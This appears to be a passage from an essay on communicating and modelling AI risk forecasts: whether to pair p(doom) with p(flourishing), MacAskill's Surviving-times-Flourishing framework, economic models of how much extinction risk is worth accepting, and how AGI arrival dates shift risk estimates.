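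A pair of numbers alone, such as "10% doom, 60% flourishing", is closer to a message without a rebuttal. The research suggests that its author would do better to address the misreading directly: "You may think I'm sure AI will kill us. I'm not. I think there's a 10% chance of that and a 60% chance of a very good future." The explicit denial might correct the misreading more effectively than the second number.

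This research also differs from the case of p(doom) in what the speaker adds to a one-sided message. Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022) write in *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* that one-sided messages usually mention only benefits. Health officials and advertisers gain credibility by admitting a drawback because people expect them to hide it. Someone known for warning about AI would be adding a benefit. That could also be credible, because their audience doesn't expect it from them, but an AI executive who added a benefit would be saying what people expect from a salesman.

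*Counterfinality*, a paper on how people choose means to a goal, describes the findings on two-sided messages as mixed. It gives two explanations for why a drawback can make a product more attractive. The speaker may seem more honest, or people may connect the drawback with a benefit, so that high-calorie ice cream sounds tastier. AI that could kill everyone may likewise sound more powerful, and therefore more valuable. If readers make that connection, a high p(doom) beside a high p(flourishing) could work as advertising even when the speaker is sincere.

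### Experiments on warnings of extinction

More direct evidence comes from tests of how people react to news about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

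The existential headlines changed people's views slightly. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses.

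Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as Shendruk fears. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be due to chance. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones throughout. These results weaken the claim that a few headlines about extinction distract ordinary readers, at least right after they read them. Editors and legislators, who have limited space and time, could still be distracted.

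The experiments don't test the caricature argument, because no group read about both dangers and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants for their views on AI, not on the people issuing the warnings. The small effects do suggest that a few alarming headlines are unlikely to convince many readers that the world is about to end.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Drawing on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they argue that concern rises more when messages describe closer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and were looking for messages that move the public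 to act, not for ways to convey one person's beliefs accurately. But if extinction is too remote for most people to connect with their lives, a utopia in 2100 may be too.

An inexpensive survey experiment could test whether adding a p(flourishing) helps readers understand an author's views. Researchers could show one group a statement with only a 10% p(doom), a second group the same statement plus a 60% p(flourishing), and a third group the 10% plus a sentence saying that the author doesn't expect disaster. They could ask everyone what the author believes, and whether the author likes technology or is trying to sell something. The extra number would be unnecessary if the second group understood the author no better than the third, and harmful if the second group was more likely to suspect a sales pitch.

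### Objections to a second number

Companies can use a high p(flourishing) to justify a race. An executive who announces a 75% chance that things go really well is also promoting a product, and hurrying sounds more reasonable when the promised benefits are larger. But a high p(flourishing) doesn't by itself support hurrying. For example, someone might give a race a 15% chance of doom and a 65% chance of flourishing, and slower development a 5% chance of doom and a 70% chance of flourishing. Both chances of flourishing are high, but slower development has the better odds of flourishing and of avoiding doom. Publishing estimates for each policy, as Yudkowsky wants people to do for doom, would therefore guard against misuse, though the 65% would still be easy to exploit if quoted without the comparison. Alexander's good-outcome figures would do little to justify a race, and he supports activism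 for a pause, though nervously.

People already argue about different things because they define doom differently, and they would have to define flourishing too. Alexander's probability of utopia, for example, falls from 40% to 20% if people alive today judge it instead of the people living in it. The philosopher William MacAskill sets a standard for flourishing far above survival, and Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argues that much more is at stake in reaching it than in surviving. Someone who meant only "we survive and live comfortably" could publish a much higher number than someone who shared MacAskill's standard.

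A speaker can manage this problem by describing the good outcome in one sentence and saying who is judging it. Without that description, a p(flourishing) is likely to add more confusion than it removes. The second estimate can even make it easier to notice that the first is unclear. Alexander's readers can see that his p(doom) probably covers only elimination because he lists other disasters and gives them their own probability.

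Headlines may still omit the good-outcome estimate, as they did with Amodei's. But publishing it leaves a record that someone misrepresented by a journalist can point to, as Alexander can now point to his list. This helps with readers who check and later writers who try to be fair, but does little for the much larger number of people who see only a headline. A speaker who wants to reach them could put both numbers in one short sentence, which makes it harder to quote one without the other, though a post on X about Amodei's interview quoted only the 25%.

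The caricature argument also gives people a motive to choose a number for how it makes them look. Explaining why he hasn't adjusted his 20% p(doom) for a possible pause in AI development, Alexander admits that he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low". The same temptation would apply to a p(flourishing), probably more strongly, because people would publish it partly to avoid seeming gloomy. An AI researcher who privately gave flourishing 30% might say 60% to avoid being called a doomer, and readers would then know less about that researcher's beliefs than if they had heard only the p(doom).

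## What counts as flourishing, and how decisions weigh it against catastrophe

Amodei's 25% and 75% would fit the view that superintelligence will either kill everyone or give people nearly everything they could want, depending on whether researchers solve alignment first. On this view, p(flourishing) is 1 minus p(doom).

The blog post *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* gives an admittedly simplified version of the standard story on LessWrong. In that story, the probability distribution over how good the future will be is bimodal (two-peaked), with one peak near 0% of the possible value, another near 100%, and very little in between.

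The post's author has a much flatter graph, partly because AI may improve gradually. Weaker systems would then change the world, and probably make it more resilient, before any system could take over. AI abilities may also stay uneven, superhuman at mathematics, for example, but not at much else. These points mostly lower the chance of a sudden catastrophe. The upper peak is flatter too because, even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, people might never try anything as ambitious as working out what humanity would want if it were wiser and having AI pursue that. The author expects a compromise between many groups and individuals, much like the present.

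The post lists these reasons briefly, with little evidence. A defender of the two-outcome view could answer that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence will have a very long time to think, and that few people are cruel enough to oppose a wonderful future for everyone else. But people who don't oppose such a future may still fail to work out what it requires, and the philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity is likely to fail at this.

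### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the first in a series of essays from the research group Forethought, argues that humanity will probably survive this century but end up with a future only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a scale for saying that one future is "a fraction as good" as another. Extinction is worth 0%, and the best feasible future, defined as one so good that there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance of things going better, is worth 100%. Gambles between the two fix the values in between. A guaranteed future is worth 50% if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction, and 10% if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. A future is "mostly great" if it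 is worth at least 50%, and a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 90%.

A future that scores 10% could still be wonderful to live in. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse worries that the scale makes low-scoring futures sound barren. Even our own world without any of its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### Surviving multiplied by Flourishing

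MacAskill calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that nothing this century locks humanity into a future worth roughly zero. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He illustrates this with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

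Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that from 8% to 10% (1 × 0.1), a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80% (0.8 × 1), a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

The factor of 36 compares completely solving Flourishing with completely solving Surviving, and nobody can do either. In *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), a longer version of the argument that MacAskill wrote with Phil Trammell, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth 8 times as much as one percentage point of Surviving. The rest of the gap is due to Flourishing having 90 points of room for improvement, while Surviving has only 20.

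Someone choosing a project also needs to know how many percentage points a year of work would gain. MacAskill considers this the greatest weakness in his case, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. People already want to survive, so a campaigner against extinction only has to convince them that the danger is real. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. A campaigner for the rights of digital minds has to make people care about something most don't care about now, and perhaps make sacrifices for it. A single company can also fund alignment research, but rules about digital minds or distant space would need wide agreement.

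MacAskill's Flourishing is an expected value, so it can't be read as a p(flourishing). A value of 10% could mean that every surviving future is worth 10% of the best possible one, so the chance of a eutopia is zero. It could also mean that one surviving future in ten is the best possible and the rest are almost worthless.

The 10% sets an upper limit on p(flourishing), as long as no future is worse than extinction. If humanity survives, the chance of a mostly great future can't exceed 20%, because a 20% chance of a future worth 50% accounts for the whole 10%. Multiplying by the 80% chance of survival gives a p(flourishing) of at most 16%. Amodei's 75% is nearly five times that limit, although his probability of catastrophe is only slightly higher than MacAskill's.

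These figures also show a problem with the usual definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Losing half of that potential sounds drastic, and someone who accepted MacAskill's figures and counted every loss at least that large as doom would have a p(doom) of at least 84% instead of 20%. MacAskill avoids this problem by counting only futures worth almost nothing as failures to survive.

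### How a wonderful future could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. In it, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that such a world, which most people would call flourishing, could still lose most of the value it might have had, through mistakes its inhabitants might never notice.

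For example, if digital minds can be harmed and greatly outnumber people, treating them as property could be a moral disaster. Giving them all the vote could also go wrong, because they might soon outvote humanity and abandon whatever is distinctive about human values. A civilisation could also be wrong about wellbeing. If it believed only pleasure matters, it might fill space with blissful machines that have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. But if only conscious experience does matter, a civilisation of artists and explorers would be wasting resources that could have produced far more happiness. Letting the first arrivals claim other star systems could be another mistake, because it could leave nearly all resources with a tiny group.

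History gives the argument some support. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Today people raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. Forethought compares today's rich countries to Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth. A medieval peasant might think these countries had reached it, but few people who live in them think their society is close to perfect.

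In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reach about 0.48. The average future is about 6.5% as good as a future at that level.

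The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were averaged, a future that scored 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth would be worth 80% of the maximum instead of nothing. Some goods seem to multiply, since chronic pain can ruin a life otherwise going well, but nobody has shown that the value of a civilisation works this way. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, objects that the factors can't fall below zero, even though a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. If enough futures were like that, Flourishing would be negative, and improving humanity's chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse. MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive.

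### Is MacAskill's risk figure too low?

Many people who work on AI safety think a 20% risk of catastrophe is too optimistic. Forethought cites lower estimates of about 4% from Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters for extinction this century. It also cites Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risks. Ord's estimate dates from 2020 and the superforecasters' from 2022, before the recent advances in AI.

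Flourishing can remain the larger problem even when the risk of catastrophe is high. If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, solving the flourishing problem gains S × (1 − F) and solving the survival problem gains (1 − S) × F. The first gain is larger whenever S is larger than F. With Flourishing at 10%, survival becomes the larger problem only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 90%. At Irving's 50%, the flourishing problem is still 9 times larger. At 95%, the survival problem is about twice as large, and Forethought concedes that the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom).

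Someone who holds the two-outcome view disagrees with MacAskill mainly about F, so they can have the same p(doom) but opposite priorities. If the risk is 50% and a surviving future is worth 95% of the best possible, failing to survive is a problem 19 times larger than surviving but falling short of the best future.

MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needed rescuing is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If a catastrophe would have happened without someone's intervention, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. Expected Flourishing in the rescued world is then

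0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

That is about a fifth of the 10% average. The example assumes that the danger comes mostly from bad government. If it comes from alignment being technically hard, even a well-run world could face catastrophe, and the reduction would be much smaller.

### Is his standard too demanding?

Critics' best argument comes from the gambles that define the scale. If a common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would presumably refuse that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

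Moorhouse and MacAskill defend this view by examining which theories of value would make a near-best future easy to reach. On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these theories an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such theories can seem fanatical, because they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

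A theory can try to avoid this by putting a ceiling on value, but if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, the good reaches its limit while even a little suffering still subtracts from the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of theories that are easier to satisfy, and they consider those implausible. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes less demanding views as "not totally doomed".

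This argument is more persuasive to readers who trust theories of value over their own reaction to the gamble. Someone who would reject anything worse than a 90% chance of eutopia values a common-sense utopia 90% as much as eutopia. If that person expects Flourishing to be 80% overall and also puts the chance of survival at 80%, then the risk of not surviving and the shortfall in Flourishing are equally large problems.

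MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. He prefers this to aiming at a detailed utopia, partly because earlier attempts at utopia did so much harm. Viatopia would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. If p(flourishing) meant the chance of reaching viatopia by 2100, it would be easier to judge than if it covered the next billion years, though people would still disagree about which ways of making decisions count as careful.

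### One person, four answers

A researcher with a p(doom) of 20% could give a lower p(flourishing) as the standard for flourishing rises, even though her expectations stay the same. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Standard for flourishing | p(flourishing) | Middle outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Better than today | 65% | 15% |
| Common-sense utopia or better | 35% | 45% |
| At least half as good as the best feasible future | 10% | 70% |
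| At least 90% as good as the best feasible future | 4% | 76% |

She could honestly publish any of these four numbers, but the first would make her sound like an enthusiast and the last like a pessimist. Alexander's probability of utopia also halves when people alive today are the judges. One survey of AI researchers divides the future into five outcomes instead of two or three.

### How much risk is a good future worth?

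A government deciding whether to allow advanced AI has to compare the possible loss with the possible gain. The Stanford economist Charles Jones models this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), first circulated as a working paper in 2023.

In the working paper's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and says he made up the 1% risk for illustration. How long society should use the AI depends mostly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, and society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2,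 wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start, even with a risk aversion of 1.

In a second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

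| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% is surprisingly low for infinite wealth, but it follows from a short calculation. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If death scores 0 and life today scores 6, then with a risk aversion of 2 even infinite consumption scores only 7. Ordinary growth would gradually close part of that gap, and with Jones's discounting of the future it averages 6.5. The gamble is worthwhile if

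(1 − risk) × 7 > 6.5

which means a risk below 0.5 ÷ 7, or 7.1%.

Jones considers only two outcomes, but we can add a middle one in which AI changes nothing. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, AI is equally likely to deliver infinite wealth or change nothing. The average score if people survive is then 6.75, and the largest acceptable risk falls to 0.25 ÷ 6.75, or 3.7%. If the chance of infinite wealth is only 10%, the largest acceptable risk falls to about 0.8%. A 3% p(doom) would be acceptable in the first case and far too high in the second, so a government that knew only the p(doom) couldn't tell whether to accept the risk.

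Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. In the table's last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. An extra year of healthy life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does, so the acceptable risk rises to more than 25% even for cautious people. Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly would be just within the acceptable risk if "really, really well" included such long lives, but several times too high if it meant only wealth. The comparison is rough because he may not have meant extinction.

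Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from about 30% to 91%. Jones's method also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and they should use lower limits than his.

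### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the future into more than two outcomes. The two economists consider transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They ask for four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives.
- p₂: given that, it takes over the most important decisions.
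- p₃: given that, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

Doom follows from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The best outcome, which they call cornucopia, has a probability of p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). They give inputs for several hypothetical outlooks, including the three below.

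| Outlook | Doom | No transformative AI | It arrives, but people stay in control | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |

The three p(doom) figures are close together, but the chance of cornucopia ranges from about 6% to 65%. Growiec and Prettner think slow human decisions would hold back growth, so their definition of cornucopia requires a benevolent AI to take over. Someone who counts any permanent loss of human control as doom would put the third outlook's p(doom) at 80%.

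Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest extinction risk that a planner who wants the best for humanity would accept. The planner must choose between slow growth without an AI takeover and a takeover that leads to either abundance or immediate extinction. With growth of 30% a year after a takeover, 1.75% without one, and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if risk aversion is 1. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but the table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) At 2, it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

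Much of that difference comes from how good they assume life already is. Their formula gives no value to life at a minimum level of consumption, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. On that assumption, life today is already almost as good as wealth can make it. If people instead consume 50 times the minimum, roughly the gap Jones gives between the United States and the poorest countries, the same formula allows a risk of 8.8% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and 1.1% at 2. Those limits are still below many published p(doom) figures, so they still support caution, but the 0.28% limit is far less certain than it looks.

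Growiec and Prettner also warn that a few political leaders and executives will probably make the real decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. A leader with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 40% chance of extinction that a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would reject, even if the two agreed on p(doom) and the chance of cornucopia.

Both models compare using AI with going without it, though a society could also wait. Jones notes that delay may be best while research is still making AI safer. On MacAskill's scale, waiting loses very little value if it doesn't damage the long-term future. If a delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% and left Flourishing at 10%, the expected value of the future would rise from 8% to 9.5%. People who are old or ill now would lose most from the delay, because they might die before AI produced a cure.

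## How the assumed arrival date of AGI changes the estimates

Delaying AGI reduces the risk of catastrophe only if AGI that arrives later is safer than AGI that arrives sooner. A single p(doom) doesn't show whether its author believes this. To make it clear, a forecaster can divide the future into periods and give two probabilities for each: the chance that AGI arrives then, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall estimate is the sum, over all the periods, of

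P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(doom | AGI arrives in the period)

The expected arrival date of AGI affects a person's overall p(doom) only if they think the chance of catastrophe depends on when AGI arrives. If they think that chance is much lower for later arrival dates, they should raise their p(doom) when they start to expect AGI sooner.

### Lifland's five periods

Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, knew of many surveys about AI risk or timelines but none on how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. In September 2022 he posted his own estimates in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) and asked readers of LessWrong and a related forum for theirs. The last two columns below show a hypothetical case in which AGI arrives much sooner but his risk estimate for each period stays the same.

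| AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Lifland's chance of arrival | Adds to total | Illustrative chance of arrival | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 50% | 30% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 30% | 16.5% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
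| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 56% |

In the illustration, raising the chance of AGI by 2030 from 9% to 50% increases the total risk by less than six percentage points. Lifland's risk falls by only five points from one arrival period to the next, so his total would be between 45% and 65% whatever his timelines were.

The risk falls slowly because Lifland thought extra time would probably make little difference in two of the three ways humanity might succeed. He put 10% on alignment turning out to be fairly easy, in which case extra years would hardly matter. He put 20% on researchers solving it through hard technical work without much help from governments, and thought extra time would matter most there. He put another 20% on hard technical work aided by a lot of coordination to slow AI development. He thought more time would probably help a little in that case, but he wasn't sure, because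 the companies or countries leading a later race might not care about alignment at all.

Lifland called his answer exploratory. One reader asked how he defined AGI. The definition affects both columns of his estimates, because a weak definition makes an early arrival more likely but also less dangerous.

### Steeper answers

The thread led to a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), which shows a much steeper fall in risk, from 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 to 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. Combining these risks with Lifland's timelines gives a total of about 22%, and using the illustrative timelines instead gives 36.5%. This is an increase of about two-thirds, compared with about a tenth for Lifland's total under the same change in timelines.

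A steep fall in risk with later arrival also concentrates the danger in the early years. On Lifland's timelines, AGI had a 9% chance of arriving before 2030, but with the Metaculus risks those years account for a fifth of the total risk. This supports the recommendation in *AGI x-risk timelines* to watch for the point when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and treat it as "crunch time". Lifland's timelines already met that standard in 2022, though they did not reach an even chance of AGI until about 2050.

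A small LessWrong poll found a smaller drop. In *Results prediction thread about how different factors affect*, 26 people gave a median 50% chance of an extinction-level catastrophe if someone develops AGI on 1 January 2030, and 41% if someone develops it at any time before 2100. The second question includes early dates, so the median for only late dates was probably lower than 41%. The AGI's purpose made more difference than the date, with the median for 2030 falling to 28% if its sole task was to answer questions.

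About half of the answers in that poll were below 10% or above 90%. People with such extreme views have little reason to change their estimates based on when they expect AGI to arrive. Someone who is already 98% sure that AGI will kill everyone can't become much surer if they expect it sooner.

### Why an early arrival may be more dangerous

The simplest reason an earlier arrival date raises estimates of catastrophe is that people would have less time to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems" it creates.

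*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that the risk of existential catastrophe would have been 50% if someone had built superintelligence in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Both figures are guesses, and together they imply that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. When the assumed arrival date moves from the late 2020s to about 2050, Lifland's risk estimate falls by less than half a point per year of delay and the Metaculus estimate by about 1.5 points, so the paper's guess of one point is between them.

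The straight line is also a guess, since progress could slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field. The paper adds that it could speed up shortly before AGI arrives because researchers can then experiment on systems much like the ones that will matter, whereas work done decades earlier may turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI. If so, a year gained just before AGI is worth more than a year gained long before it.

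Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* If full automation happens by the end of 2027, they expect no binding international agreements on advanced AI, no major US government investment in AI safety research, and limited use of AI by governments. By 2035, officials would have had years of experience with today's systems. More people would be working on safety, and they could draw on another eight years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

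### Why it may not be

Taylor and MacAskill think the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AGI arrives later, but they take one objection especially seriously. Today's systems learn from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values before developers start training them to behave well. Later systems might learn mainly by winning strategy games such as StarCraft, and could be much harder to teach to care about people. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably be the current kind, which may be safer.

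Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. OpenAI's chief executive argued in a statement reposted on LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* that short timelines with a slow takeoff are probably the safest combination. He thought coordination would be easier if AGI came soon. Fewer developers can presumably build the most advanced systems now than will be able to later, and a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than dozens can.

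Altman also thought that an early AGI would have less spare computing power. If the world has a huge stock of chips (a "compute overhang") when someone discovers how to build AGI, developers can quickly run millions of copies or train a much larger system. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar case and notes that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang, because chips would keep improving during the ban. The post also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because people can then study the systems that are dangerous.

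Altman's argument depends on the takeoff being slow. In September 2026 he said that models were developing faster than people could anticipate and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If he is right, timelines may be short without the slow takeoff that was supposed to make them safe.

### Late because it is hard, or late because people waited

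Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AGI arrives later, the opposite of Altman's conclusion. Software improvements can feed back into AI research faster than chip factory improvements, and people will probably automate the software work first. If each improvement is difficult and expensive, AGI will arrive late and then improve slowly.

This disagreement can reverse the effect of the arrival date. Suppose the risk is 20% with a slow takeoff and 50% with a fast one. If an early AGI has a 70% chance of a slow takeoff and a late one has a 40% chance, early arrival carries a 29% risk and late arrival a 38% risk. If Forethought is right and those chances are swapped, early arrival carries the 38% risk.

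Both sides could be right about different kinds of delay. If AGI arrives in 2050 because it was hard to build, takeoff will probably be slow, but if it arrives then because governments banned large training runs in 2028, there may be an enormous overhang and a fast takeoff. Lifland's 45% for arrival after 2060 is probably mostly about worlds where AGI is hard to build, and a government can't create that situation by ordering a pause. To judge a pause, it would need an estimate for AGI that arrives late because of the pause.

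The overhang objection is weaker against a pause that ends gradually. Scott Alexander wants the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres and limit training to a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers can test each generation of AI thoroughly before the next. Developers could then use new computing power a little at a time.

### Dangers that build up during a delay

A trustworthy superintelligence might protect people from other disasters, so the later it arrives, the longer they may go without that protection. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as people live with it. A step risk comes from one dangerous transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

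The paper takes its figures for other dangers from Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks combined. Together these add only a few thousandths of a percentage point of risk a year, while a year of safety research is assumed to remove one percentage point. The paper considers future technologies such as synthetic biology a much greater danger and the strongest reason to hurry.

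Alexander's guesses are far higher. For a 30-year pause, he gives a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with engineered diseases, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through some kind of social decline. These "fake numbers", as he calls them, add up to about half a percentage point a year. Waiting is still worthwhile if each year of delay lowers AI risk by one point, as the paper assumes, but it slightly increases the total risk if AI risk falls only as slowly as Lifland thought. Alexander still favours a pause on balance, partly because it might not last 30 years and he considers a five-year pause an easy choice.

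People also die of ordinary causes while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AGI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer expected life whenever

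(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which allows a risk of up to 97%.

In Bostrom's analysis, how long to wait for safer AI depends on how quickly the risk falls. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast, and waiting usually achieves little if it hardly falls at all. The longest waits make sense when safety research is fairly slow but still useful. In many of his cases, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

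Whether it is better to launch AGI now or wait depends on whose interests count, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by one point a year. Launching now gives people alive today an expected 700 years each. If they wait a year, the chance of success rises to 51%, but about 2.5% of them die first, and the average falls to about 697 years. So waiting is slightly worse for them, even though it makes humanity more likely to survive. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, criticises this single-minded focus on people alive today. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his paper doesn't show that hurrying is best overall.

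### What the date does to p(flourishing)

Taylor and MacAskill each used a rough calculation to test whether a later arrival that makes catastrophe less likely also makes flourishing more likely by the same amount. The calculations appear in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, another version of their note. They assumed that AI does not take over and estimated the chance of avoiding four other failures over roughly the next century. Each row assumes that nothing in the rows above it has gone wrong.

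| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor: fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything; chance of avoiding this | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Taylor: chance of avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Taylor: chance that enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Taylor: chance that they don't go wrong when refining their values or bargaining with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
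| Taylor's result | 21% | 27% | 14% |
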